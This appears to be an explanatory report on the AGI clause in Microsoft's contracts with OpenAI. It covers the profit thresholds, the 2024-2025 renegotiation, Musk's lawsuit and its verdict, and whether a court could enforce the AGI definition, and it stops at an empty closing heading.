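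The figures of $275 billion and $6.08 billion need more caution. They come from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk was paying. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained that his answers rested on facts that Molo expected to prove, and Field and Lopatto noted that he framed nearly everything as a hypothetical. Still, the $6.08 billion looks like a contract term. Schizer said it came from valuing the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million, and $6.08 billion is exactly 100 times that, the same multiple that OpenAI gave its first outside investors.

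Schizer used the figures to argue that the nonprofit had done badly, since it would receive about 2 percent of the $275 billion and Microsoft would receive 15 times as much. This comparison omits the "residual interest" that, Lopatto and Field report, the nonprofit received for its assets in addition to its stake as a partner. The residual interest entitled it to whatever remained after OpenAI had paid everyone's targets. It would have paid nothing if OpenAI had made $200 billion, but if AGI had made trillions, the nonprofit would have received most of the money.

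OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer. One, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. This finding responds to a claim about how nonprofits normally behave, but it does not help determine whether $275 billion was the right total.

The figures can mostly be reconciled because they cover different groups of investors. The $275 billion is the total for everyone, and Microsoft's $92 billion is a third of it. The $100 billion covers only the "earliest investors". If that group includes Microsoft at $92 billion, about $8 billion remains for the others. At a multiple of 100, that limit would correspond to a combined investment of $80 million, a plausible amount for the small first round. Alternatively, the $100 billion could be Microsoft's $92 billion plus the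 nonprofit's $6.08 billion, rounded up from about $98 billion. The Information's passage does not list the investors, so either explanation could be right.

It makes sense that the AGI threshold would follow the smaller total, because Microsoft had the most reason to negotiate this protection. It had an exclusive licence to lose, while later investors held only a claim on profits. But a threshold of $100 billion would not have guaranteed that Microsoft could collect in full, because some of that money would have gone to later investors if OpenAI had to pay them at the same time.

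### A threshold that could move away

According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's target was to rise with inflation and by an additional 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. GeekWire reports that the 20 percent increase appeared in a footnote to Smith's memo.

Leaving out inflation, four 20% increases multiply the target by about 2.07, raising Microsoft's $92 billion to about $191 billion. The table applies the same increases to the reported AGI threshold, on the assumption that the threshold was tied to the targets.

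| Yearly increases so far | Microsoft's target | AGI threshold, if it rose at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $100 billion |
| One | $110 billion | $120 billion |
| Two | $132 billion | $144 billion |
| Three | $159 billion | $173 billion |
| Four | $191 billion | $207 billion |

The Information's wording gives some support to that assumption. It describes the threshold as the maximum profits to which investors "are entitled", and puts those profits at $100 billion at the time. If investors became entitled to more, the threshold would rise too. But the companies may have fixed the amount when they signed the agreement.

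With a rising threshold, OpenAI would have had to increase its systems' earning power by more than 20 percent a year to get closer to AGI as the contract defined it. The first increase would have added $20 billion, and five increases would have brought the threshold to about $249 billion by 2029, when OpenAI expected its first annual profit. OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to claim sufficient AGI early, based on a forecast, while Microsoft would have gained from every year of delay.

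Schizer pointed out that each increase would also have reduced the nonprofit's residual profits, because OpenAI had to pay investors their larger targets first. Few of the increases can have taken effect before the recapitalization of October 2025, which removed the cap on Microsoft's return and replaced its claim on profits with ordinary shares. OpenAI valued those shares at about $135 billion.

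### Did Microsoft have a right to AGI after 2023?

Accounts of the 2023 agreement conflict on whether Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared AGI. Wired reported in 2025, citing anonymous sources, that a declaration would cut Microsoft off. According to The Decoder's summary, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

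The trial did not settle the question, and two reports of the same day's testimony differ. Luciano-Adams writes that Molo described Microsoft's expanded access under the 2023 terms as "now inclusive of AGI". Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added those rights. Both could be accurate if "initial" refers only to the 2019 and 2021 agreements, but then the 2025 restructuring would have added rights that Microsoft already had.

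There is better evidence that some exclusion survived until October 2025. When OpenAI announced that month's agreement, it wrote that Microsoft's rights "now" included models developed after AGI, which suggests that they had not before. OpenAI was still stating publicly in 2024 that the licences excluded AGI, and the CMA found the same in 2025.

The evidence on the other side is one anonymous source and a lawyer's description of a contract. Molo was trying to show that Microsoft had gained increasing control over OpenAI, so he had a reason to describe Microsoft's rights broadly. But he was questioning Nadella about the deal in front of Microsoft's own lawyers, so inventing a term would have been risky. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged Molo's point about the engineers, but does not report an answer about AGI.

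Most of these accounts would be consistent if the 2023 agreement let Microsoft keep using AGI until it became *sufficient* AGI. Molo's statement to the court that the licence included AGI would then have been true. Wired's sources would have been right that Microsoft could still lose access, although a declaration by the board might not have been enough to cause it. The Information's source would have been nearly right too, because the licence ran only through 2030 and might well have expired before OpenAI could reach a threshold of $100 billion or more. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the CMA's finding, which contains no distinction between AGI and sufficient AGI.

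The text of the 2023 agreement would settle the matter. Smith's memo might too, since it explained the investment to Microsoft's directors, who would have wanted to know when the company could lose the technology it was paying for. Press reports of the memo cover only the money. The companies still seem to have thought the AGI clause mattered. By December 2024, according to The Decoder, they were reportedly considering removing it, which would have been pointless if Microsoft already had everything it wanted.

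## Why did the clause become a dispute in 2024 and 2025?

The AGI clause became a dispute when OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to become a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft could refuse and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. Its main risk in refusing was that OpenAI's board might declare AGI before then. OpenAI therefore benefited from keeping that possibility open, and Microsoft made removing the clause one of its conditions for agreeing to the change.

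Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from anonymous sources close to one company or the other, who had an interest in how the talks were reported. Documents and testimony from Musk's lawsuit give firmer evidence about Microsoft's veto and the final agreement.

### How the partnership soured

In autumn 2023 Altman asked Nadella for billions of dollars more. *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported in the New York Times that Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after OpenAI's board fired Altman that November. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 and kept asking for money and computing power, but for months Microsoft refused. In March 2024 Microsoft paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, an OpenAI competitor. It put Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman,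 in charge of a new group, and two people told the reporters that he was also leading an effort to replace OpenAI's services.

Computing power was a particular grievance for OpenAI. Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*, which quotes the same New York Times story, reports that OpenAI expected its computing costs to rise from at least $5.4 billion in 2024 to $37.5 billion a year by 2029. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to an exception to the contract so that OpenAI could rent about $10 billion of computing from Oracle. Some OpenAI employees still complained that if another company built human-level AI first, Microsoft would be to blame for not supplying enough computing power.

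The AGI clause made this arrangement awkward, since Microsoft was supplying the computers for a project and would lose some of its rights if the project succeeded. There is no evidence that Microsoft held back computing power for that reason, and the expense is enough to explain its reluctance.

Microsoft also had complaints. The Decoder, summarizing a June 2025 report by The Information, writes that Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology. His teams had trouble understanding how OpenAI got its models to use "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. He took the matter to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. So Microsoft was already having trouble getting what the contract promised before anyone had declared AGI.

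At the end of 2024, OpenAI itself was considering giving up the clause. Today in the Markets' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft*, a copy of a Financial Times report of 6 December, describes board discussions about dropping it so that Microsoft would keep investing. The board had not made a final decision. Altman told a conference that week that OpenAI's founders had not known how much capital they would need, and would have chosen a different structure if they had.

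According to The Information, OpenAI was refusing to drop the clause by June 2025. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had learned how much Microsoft wanted in return for its consent. Dropping the clause was one of the few things OpenAI could offer that Microsoft badly wanted, and OpenAI had no reason to concede it before the two companies had settled everything else. The Financial Times still expected the clause to be removed, which is consistent with OpenAI keeping it to trade.

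### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI announced on 27 December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, a plan it called "Project Watershed" internally, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could block the plan because the 2019 partnership agreement required investors to approve "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure. Investors' votes counted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it a veto. Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but that its approval rights covered the conversion.

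OpenAI also had a deadline. Criddle, Kinder and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could cut its $30 billion investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete the conversion by the end of the year. Investors in OpenAI's two latest funding rounds had also agreed that their shares would turn into debt if the conversion failed. GeekWire went further, reporting that the SoftBank financing could not proceed without the conversion. People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that they expected investors to stay despite a delay, though they would have had good reason to say this during a negotiation whether or not they believed it.

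One person close to Microsoft called the status quo acceptable and said the company was ready to "run it through" to 2030. Until then, Microsoft would keep selling access to OpenAI's models and collecting 20 percent of its revenue. Another person who had discussed the talks with Microsoft's executives said that investors cared about Microsoft's revenue, and that the proposed deal would have the company give up some of it in return for shares.

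Even so, a veto that deprived OpenAI of capital would have damaged Microsoft's own investment. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside investor and earned money from its growth. A person close to OpenAI argued that Microsoft also needed OpenAI's technology to keep up with Google and Meta. But Microsoft was reducing that dependence, for instance by offering its cloud customers Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI.

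The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A low valuation helped Microsoft because it was exchanging a capped claim on profits for a percentage of the whole company. If both sides had agreed that the claim was worth $60 billion, for example, Microsoft would have been entitled to 34 percent of the shares at a valuation of $177 billion, but only 17 percent at $353 billion.

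### OpenAI's threats

In June 2025, journalists citing anonymous sources reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring a coding agent to be AGI. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests code and corrects its own mistakes. The agent they discussed would have had to outperform a highly skilled human programmer.

Such a declaration would have greatly stretched the 2019 definition, since programming is only one kind of work. OpenAI could have replied that an agent that writes software well can automate other jobs by writing programs to do them. But this is a better argument that the agent would lead to AGI than that it already was AGI.

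The idea makes more sense as a bargaining threat, because the two companies competed directly in coding. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy the coding startup Windsurf. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) explains that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything it acquired, and that OpenAI wanted an exception for Windsurf. Microsoft owned GitHub, which sold a competing product. If OpenAI's board had declared its best coding agent to be AGI, OpenAI could have kept that agent from GitHub without negotiating an exception.

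The "sufficient AGI" test of 2023 gave Microsoft some protection against this. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft had to approve the method OpenAI used to forecast a system's profits. This is narrower than a right to approve the result, and Microsoft would have had trouble rejecting a forecast made with a method it had already accepted.

But Microsoft does not seem to have relied on that protection. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely. If the profit test had fully replaced the board's older power, Microsoft would have had much less to worry about. Axios described the likely damage as serious but short of a complete cut-off, with "extremely broad rights until AGI is reached and limited access beyond that point". Microsoft was barred from building its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder,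 so it would have had trouble replacing the access it lost.

OpenAI's board probably would not have declared AGI. The company still needed Microsoft's signature on the restructuring, and a declaration would probably have ended the talks and started a lawsuit. Microsoft had also influenced who sat on the board. While arranging his return in November 2023, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella and Scott by text, and both objected to some of them. GeekWire compares this to a "shadow veto". A board chosen this way was less likely to surprise Microsoft than the one that had fired Altman.

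OpenAI could also threaten to accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Microsoft Tensions Are Reaching a Boiling Point*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal story from 16 June 2025, reports that OpenAI's executives considered this a "nuclear option". Axios warned that it could backfire, because regulators investigating the partnership might also tighten their oversight of OpenAI. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that Microsoft's "nuclear option" was to hold out, and that Microsoft was "just making OpenAI sweat".

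### What the companies were bargaining over

By mid-June the negotiators were meeting every day, and the AGI clause was one of several terms in dispute. The table combines the positions that Axios, The Decoder and the Financial Times reported.

| Term | What OpenAI wanted | What Microsoft wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AGI clause | To keep it | To remove it |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | No access to Windsurf's technology | Access beyond 2030 |
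| Revenue share | Less than 20 percent | No reduction |
| Shares in the new company | About 33 percent for Microsoft, which would give up its claim on future profits | Not reported; the talks had ranged from 20 to 49 percent |
| Cloud computing | More freedom to use other companies' servers | To give up its existing rights only for something in return |

These terms affected each other. A longer licence was worth little to Microsoft if OpenAI could end it by declaring AGI. A large stake in OpenAI partly made up for a weaker licence, because Microsoft would own a share of whatever OpenAI earned from AGI.

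The negotiators discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), usually taken to mean a system far more capable than any human. OpenAI would have kept a clause that cut Microsoft off, but the cutoff would have come much later. The change would not have fixed the underlying problem, because "superintelligence" is even harder to define than AGI. It is also unclear from the reports who would have decided when OpenAI had reached it.

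### The case for keeping the clause

OpenAI could argue that no single company should own AGI and that the clause prevented Microsoft from doing so. Microsoft already had a veto over OpenAI's structure and the exclusive right to sell access to its models. With a right to AGI as well, Microsoft would have had nearly every advantage of owning OpenAI.

There is good evidence that this concern was more than a negotiating position. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had refused Musk control partly because they felt no single person should control AGI. The same reasoning applies to a company. Musk still had this worry about Microsoft at the trial. According to Quartz, he asked whether anyone really wanted the company "controlling digital superintelligence".

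In December 2024, OpenAI's board considered dropping the clause to attract investment, which weakens the argument that the clause was essential to the mission. The board could have answered that the mission also required money, because OpenAI had to build AGI before it could share the benefits. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said at the time that the directors had a duty to keep the company "well-positioned" to pursue its mission.

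The restructuring caused a deeper difficulty because it weakened the reason for keeping AGI from Microsoft. In 2019, a declaration would have left AGI with a company that owed all returns above its investors' caps to a nonprofit. Under OpenAI's new proposal, investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap, so a declaration would leave AGI with another profit-seeking company, although the nonprofit would hold a stake in it.

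### The case for ending it

Microsoft could argue that no investor can build products on rights that its partner may end by its own judgement. By early 2025 Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. A bank that reorganizes its work around Microsoft's software expects the software to keep improving, and Microsoft could not promise this if one OpenAI board meeting might end its access to new models. Contracts usually let a company leave only after an event both sides can verify, such as a missed payment, but this clause would let OpenAI decide alone to deprive Microsoft, a competitor, of its best supplier.

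This was less of a concern in 2019, when OpenAI had few products and its board was supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was selling chatbots and business software in competition with Microsoft, and the Financial Times reported that Altman might receive shares in the restructured company for the first time. Microsoft had reason to worry about how the directors would decide even if it trusted their good faith, because directors can sincerely believe that more revenue serves the mission.

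OpenAI could fairly reply that Microsoft had accepted the clause in 2019, renewed the partnership twice, and received broad access to OpenAI's technology in return. Microsoft would also have kept the older models after a declaration.

Microsoft's argument supports changing who declares AGI more than it supports giving Microsoft access to AGI. An independent judge would have dealt with the danger of a self-interested declaration, even if the licence still excluded a genuine AGI. But Microsoft also wanted rights beyond 2030 and, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, guaranteed access even if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft had agreed in 2019 to do without that access, but it now had the leverage to negotiate for it.

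### Nadella's growth test and Altman's mile marker

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella dismissed "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", meaning chasing a score instead of the ability it is supposed to measure. He said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution and put current growth in developed countries at about 2 percent, or roughly zero after inflation. Patel worked out that 10 percent growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion.

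Nadella made these remarks four months before the two chief executives' clash over the clause became public. He was asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, and he explained why he watched customer demand before spending more on data centers. The Decoder presents the remarks as part of the clash, but none of the press reports mention Microsoft proposing a growth test for the contract.

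As a contract term, the growth test would have had one advantage: neither company could declare that it had been met. Government statisticians would publish the figures, and no single company could do much to change them. But growth is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. A system might outperform people at most jobs for years before employers reorganized their businesses around it, and Nadella told Patel that changing how companies work would be a "real challenge". Growth could also come from several laboratories' models at once, which would make it hard to tell how much OpenAI's had contributed. And since 10 percent growth before 2030 was very unlikely, the test would in practice have given Microsoft its licence for the full term.

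Later in the interview, Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labor, and Nadella replied that cognitive labor is not static. If an AI agent sorts his email, he moves on to reviewing the three drafts that matter, and if an agent learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". On this view, people keep finding new valuable work, so a system that outperforms them at most of today's jobs might not outperform them at most jobs a few years later. This matters for the contract because the 2019 definition does not specify which year's jobs count. OpenAI's board could have used the jobs of 2019, and Microsoft could have insisted on those that existed on the day of the declaration.

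Altman thought AGI was much closer. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. But he also played down the term. In December 2024, in remarks the Financial Times quoted, he said OpenAI intended to treat AGI as "a mile marker along the way" and had left itself some flexibility. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term".

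These statements can all be true, since someone can believe that AI will soon do most work and still think it pointless to argue over the day it happens. But they did not help OpenAI in the negotiations, because if AGI is only a mile marker, it is hard to explain why Microsoft should lose its rights when OpenAI reaches it. Microsoft feared the flexibility that Altman valued, because a vague definition gives more power to whoever applies it.

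The two men's public positions closely matched their companies' interests. OpenAI gained if people thought AGI was near, and Microsoft gained if they thought a declaration would be meaningless. Both men may still have been sincere. Nadella had expressed doubts about OpenAI's AGI rhetoric to an audience with no obvious connection to the contract, and Altman had talked about AGI for years before he needed leverage over Microsoft.

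### The unpublished "Five Levels" paper

There is some evidence that the clause affected what OpenAI's researchers could publish. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale of progress toward AGI, which Bloomberg then reported. The Decoder lists its five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
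4. Innovators, which can make new inventions.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI thought it was close to the second level. The scale left unclear at which level AGI began, and Fortune (2024) asked whether it was the fourth or perhaps a sixth that OpenAI had not mentioned.

In June 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had prepared but not published a research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Anonymous sources told the magazine that the Microsoft negotiations were part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership, and described the paper as an early attempt to classify stages of AI.

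Such a paper would have been inconvenient because a published scale would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue either that a model was AGI or that it was not. If the board had then declared a coding agent to be AGI, Microsoft's lawyers could have pointed out that OpenAI itself placed agents at the third of five levels. If a later model had reached the top level and the board had not declared AGI, Microsoft's critics could have asked why.

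On the other hand, the five levels had been public since the press reported them in July 2024, so by withholding the paper OpenAI kept back only the details and its official endorsement. Companies also shelve papers for ordinary reasons, such as doubts about their quality, and researchers whose work goes unpublished may be quick to suspect a commercial motive. But OpenAI denied only one motive for the delay. It could still have raised the negotiations when discussing the paper, even if they weren't the reason it held the paper back.

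The sources' account is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to stay vague about a question its researchers had something specific to say about. That would not mean the clause changed which models OpenAI built or how it trained them, and the reports contain no evidence that it did.

### From deadlock to a memorandum

On 29 July, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Nears OpenAI Agreement for Ongoing Tech Access* (2025) reported that the companies were in advanced talks on terms that would let Microsoft use OpenAI's latest technology even after OpenAI decided it had reached AGI. According to a fuller version of the story in the South China Morning Post, Microsoft was the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. The talks had begun with the size of Microsoft's stake and grown into a renegotiation of the whole relationship, as Microsoft tried to avoid suddenly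 losing access.

On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, a preliminary agreement that gave them 45 days to settle the final terms. GeekWire reports that the memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, close to the 33 percent OpenAI had suggested in June. New shares issued to SoftBank and others later reduced the stake to 27 percent. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The final agreement, which OpenAI announced on 28 October, gave Microsoft the access after AGI that it had been asking for.

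## Could a court have decided whether AGI had been reached?

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and asked a judge to rule that GPT-4, the language model it had released in March 2023, was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. The case went to trial in 2026 and ended with a verdict about deadlines. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. A lawsuit between OpenAI and Microsoft would have been more likely to answer the question. But depending on how much freedom the contract gave OpenAI's board, the judge might have ruled only on whether the board had decided honestly.

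### Musk's case for GPT-4

Musk filed his *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He wrote that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement", under which OpenAI would develop AGI as a nonprofit and share its technology unless safety required otherwise. If GPT-4 was AGI, OpenAI had broken that agreement by licensing it to Microsoft, and GPT-4 was also outside the scope of Microsoft's licence.

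Musk relied heavily on exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It had also scored 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk also quoted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4 by Microsoft's own researchers. They found its performance "strikingly close to human-level" in fields such as mathematics, medicine and law, and wrote that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

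This embarrassed Microsoft, but it did not prove Musk's point. "Still incomplete" most naturally means that GPT-4 was not yet AGI. Musk also used an easier test than the contract's. He described AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and a machine could fit that description without outperforming people at *most* work. A model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to handle a client's case, which may take months of interviews, filings and negotiation.

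Musk accepted that the contract left the decision to OpenAI's board, but he sued because he thought the board could no longer be trusted to make it. He alleged that after Altman's return in November 2023, Altman and Microsoft had chosen new directors who knew little about AI and had "every reason to delay" a finding that would end Microsoft's licence. As a result, he said, the board would never declare that AGI had been reached.

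In 2025, Microsoft feared the opposite, that the board would declare AGI too early. A court could deal with an early declaration more easily than a failure to declare, because Microsoft would lose something and could sue. If the board never declared AGI, both companies might be content. The public might lose out, but it had no rights under the contract.

Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and outside the licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, and for an injunction to put both rulings into effect. But Musk had not signed the licence or made Microsoft a defendant. Since a judgment generally binds only the parties to a case, Microsoft could have disputed the question in another court.

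### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers responded within a week. In *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), they wrote that the Founding Agreement was "a fiction" and that OpenAI had no agreement with Musk at all. If they were right, the court would never have to consider what GPT-4 could do. They quoted Musk's definition of AGI and denied in four words that GPT-4 was AGI: "(when it does not)". They also asked for a judge who specialised in complex cases, arguing that the technical facts would require expert evidence and the orders Musk wanted would require continuing supervision.

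Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a fuller argument in a memo to employees. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI leadership rejects Elon Musk lawsuit* reports that he defined AGI as a "highly autonomous" system and wrote that GPT-4 was a long way from being one. The Decoder quotes him as conceding that GPT-4 could solve "small tasks".

These statements could have hurt OpenAI in a later dispute. If its board had declared a coding agent to be AGI in 2025, Microsoft's lawyers would surely have quoted the memo to show how strictly OpenAI had read the definition the year before.

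Some outside lawyers also doubted Musk's chances. Seth Kugler, who works on corporate governance and AI, said Musk would find it "very difficult" to prove a breach based on the licensing of GPT-4, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pushes Back Against Claims in Musk Lawsuit*.

### How the question dropped out of the case

In April 2024 OpenAI asked the state court to dismiss the case, arguing that Musk's allegations, even if true, gave him no legal claim. Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024) summarizes the filings. Musk withdrew the suit in June without explanation and filed a new one in August, according to *OpenAI just dropped new Elon Musk receipts*. He filed the new suit in the federal court for Northern California.

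The new complaint contained a similar request, which legalpdf (2024) reproduced in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. Musk added two newer models, GPT-4T and GPT-4o, but he now wanted a ruling on AGI only as a fallback. His main request was for the court to declare Microsoft's licence void, which would have made it irrelevant to the licence whether any of the models was AGI.

OpenAI again denied that its models were AGI. In its April 2025 answer to the federal suit, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implied that AGI was still in the future.

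None of the accounts of the case mention a ruling on Musk's fallback request. By the trial in spring 2026, the jury was considering claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property for the purpose the donor gave it. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else. Musk could have won on both claims without proving that OpenAI had built AGI, because he argued that the founders had turned a charity he helped fund into a business.

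The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. She barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, explaining that the question was whether there had been a breach of charitable trust. AGI still came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but jurors heard about it as something OpenAI had promised to use well, and the lawyers had little reason to argue over whether it existed.

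At trial, Musk sought up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order reversing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft was by then also a defendant, and its lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that the dispute was essentially none of Microsoft's business.

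On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for about two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue and that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

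The argument about GPT-4 had other weaknesses, but it would probably have met the deadline, because OpenAI released the model less than a year before Musk first sued.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out to the Daily Journal that the jury had made "no finding on breach of charitable trust". But when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Even if Musk won the appeal, he would most likely only get another chance to argue about the charity, and AGI would again be a side issue.

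### Was the definition too vague to enforce?

If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could have brought a much simpler case, because it was a party to the contract and would have lost valuable rights. The outcome would have depended partly on which state's law governed the contract, which public accounts do not identify. Delaware, California and Washington state are all reasonable guesses, since OpenAI's companies were Delaware entities based in California and Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington. States share most of the basic rules of contract law, but they differ in how far a court may go beyond a contract's wording. The companies could also have agreed to send disputes to private arbitrators, which would have left the courts with little to decide.

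Some Microsoft executives thought the AGI clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Futurism. By this account, they never wanted to accept it, but Microsoft signed in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. The Information, however, reported that executives had few reservations about the clause. Both reports could be right if different executives held different views. But the "unenforceable" account became public in June 2025, during the negotiations, when Microsoft stood to benefit if OpenAI believed that a declaration might not survive in court.

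Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a term because it is too indefinite, generally when it gives a judge no reasonable basis for deciding whether someone has broken it or what the remedy should be. For example, an employer's promise to pay a worker "a fair share of the profits" may fail if nothing else in the contract or the parties' dealings suggests what share they meant.

The 2019 definition of AGI had gaps. A Reuters column, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, asks whether anyone could measure the milestone without using the system in the real world. Still, a judge could easily apply the definition to many systems. A chess program would fail it, and a system that ran most of the world's businesses better than people do would pass. A contract term can be enforceable even if it is vague about the cases in between. Judges routinely decide whether someone acted "reasonably"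 or whether a breach was "material".

Two other facts would have made a judge reluctant to strike out the clause. Microsoft and OpenAI had done business under their agreements for years, and courts prefer to uphold a deal that both sides have relied on. The companies had also named OpenAI's board to apply the definition. A contract that lets an appraiser set the price of a house is definite enough to enforce, even though nobody knows the price at signing. The board was less neutral than an appraiser, but that is a problem of fairness more than vagueness.

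Microsoft would also have taken a risk by asking a court to strike out the definition. If the judge had removed only the exclusion for AGI, Microsoft would have had a licence to everything. But OpenAI could have argued that it would never have granted a licence without the exclusion, so the licence had to be struck out too. Microsoft might then have lost its rights to the models it was already selling, so its lawyers would have had good reason to argue first that the system wasn't AGI.

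The Reuters column compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer when a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. Opaque terms in early bonds led to disputes over what the wording covered, and one dispute, after a 2008 hurricane, took five years. Newer bonds often rely on something easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. The comparison suggests that vague triggers are expensive, but it does not show that they are unenforceable. Microsoft and OpenAI might well have spent years in a similar dispute.

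### What a judge would have reviewed

A party that alone holds a power under a contract must usually still use it in good faith. American law includes this duty, called the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, in every contract. Crofton, Croke and Lin (2026) explain in *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award* that the covenant lets courts imply terms where a gap in the contract threatens what the parties reasonably expected when they signed. It also limits how a party can use discretion that the contract gives it. Microsoft could reasonably have expected that the board would declare AGI only if it believed that OpenAI had built it.

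The duty of good faith would have protected Microsoft mainly against dishonesty, and perhaps against a decision so unreasonable that no honest director could have made it. Microsoft could not have used it to get a better contract than the one it signed. If the contract clearly let OpenAI's board decide alone, a judge would probably not have added a requirement to hire outside testers or give Microsoft six months' notice.

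The judge would first have had to decide whether the contract made the board's answer final. If it did, the trial would have been about how the directors reached that answer. Microsoft would have asked for their emails, minutes and the test results they had seen, and called witnesses to explain when a declaration was first discussed. The judge could then have ruled for either side without deciding whether the system was AGI.

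If the contract let the board apply the definition first but did not make its decision final, a judge would have had to decide whether the board was right. Economists would have testified about which work is economically valuable, and computer scientists about how well the system did it. Courts often settle technical disputes this way, such as whether a drug infringes a patent. A judge with no training in AI could have decided the question, although two judges might easily have reached different answers about the same system.

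The "sufficient AGI" test reportedly added in 2023 would have raised questions more familiar to a court. Judges regularly assess profit forecasts when they calculate damages, and whether Microsoft had unreasonably refused to accept a forecast would have been an ordinary question for a commercial court.

### A milestone that went to court

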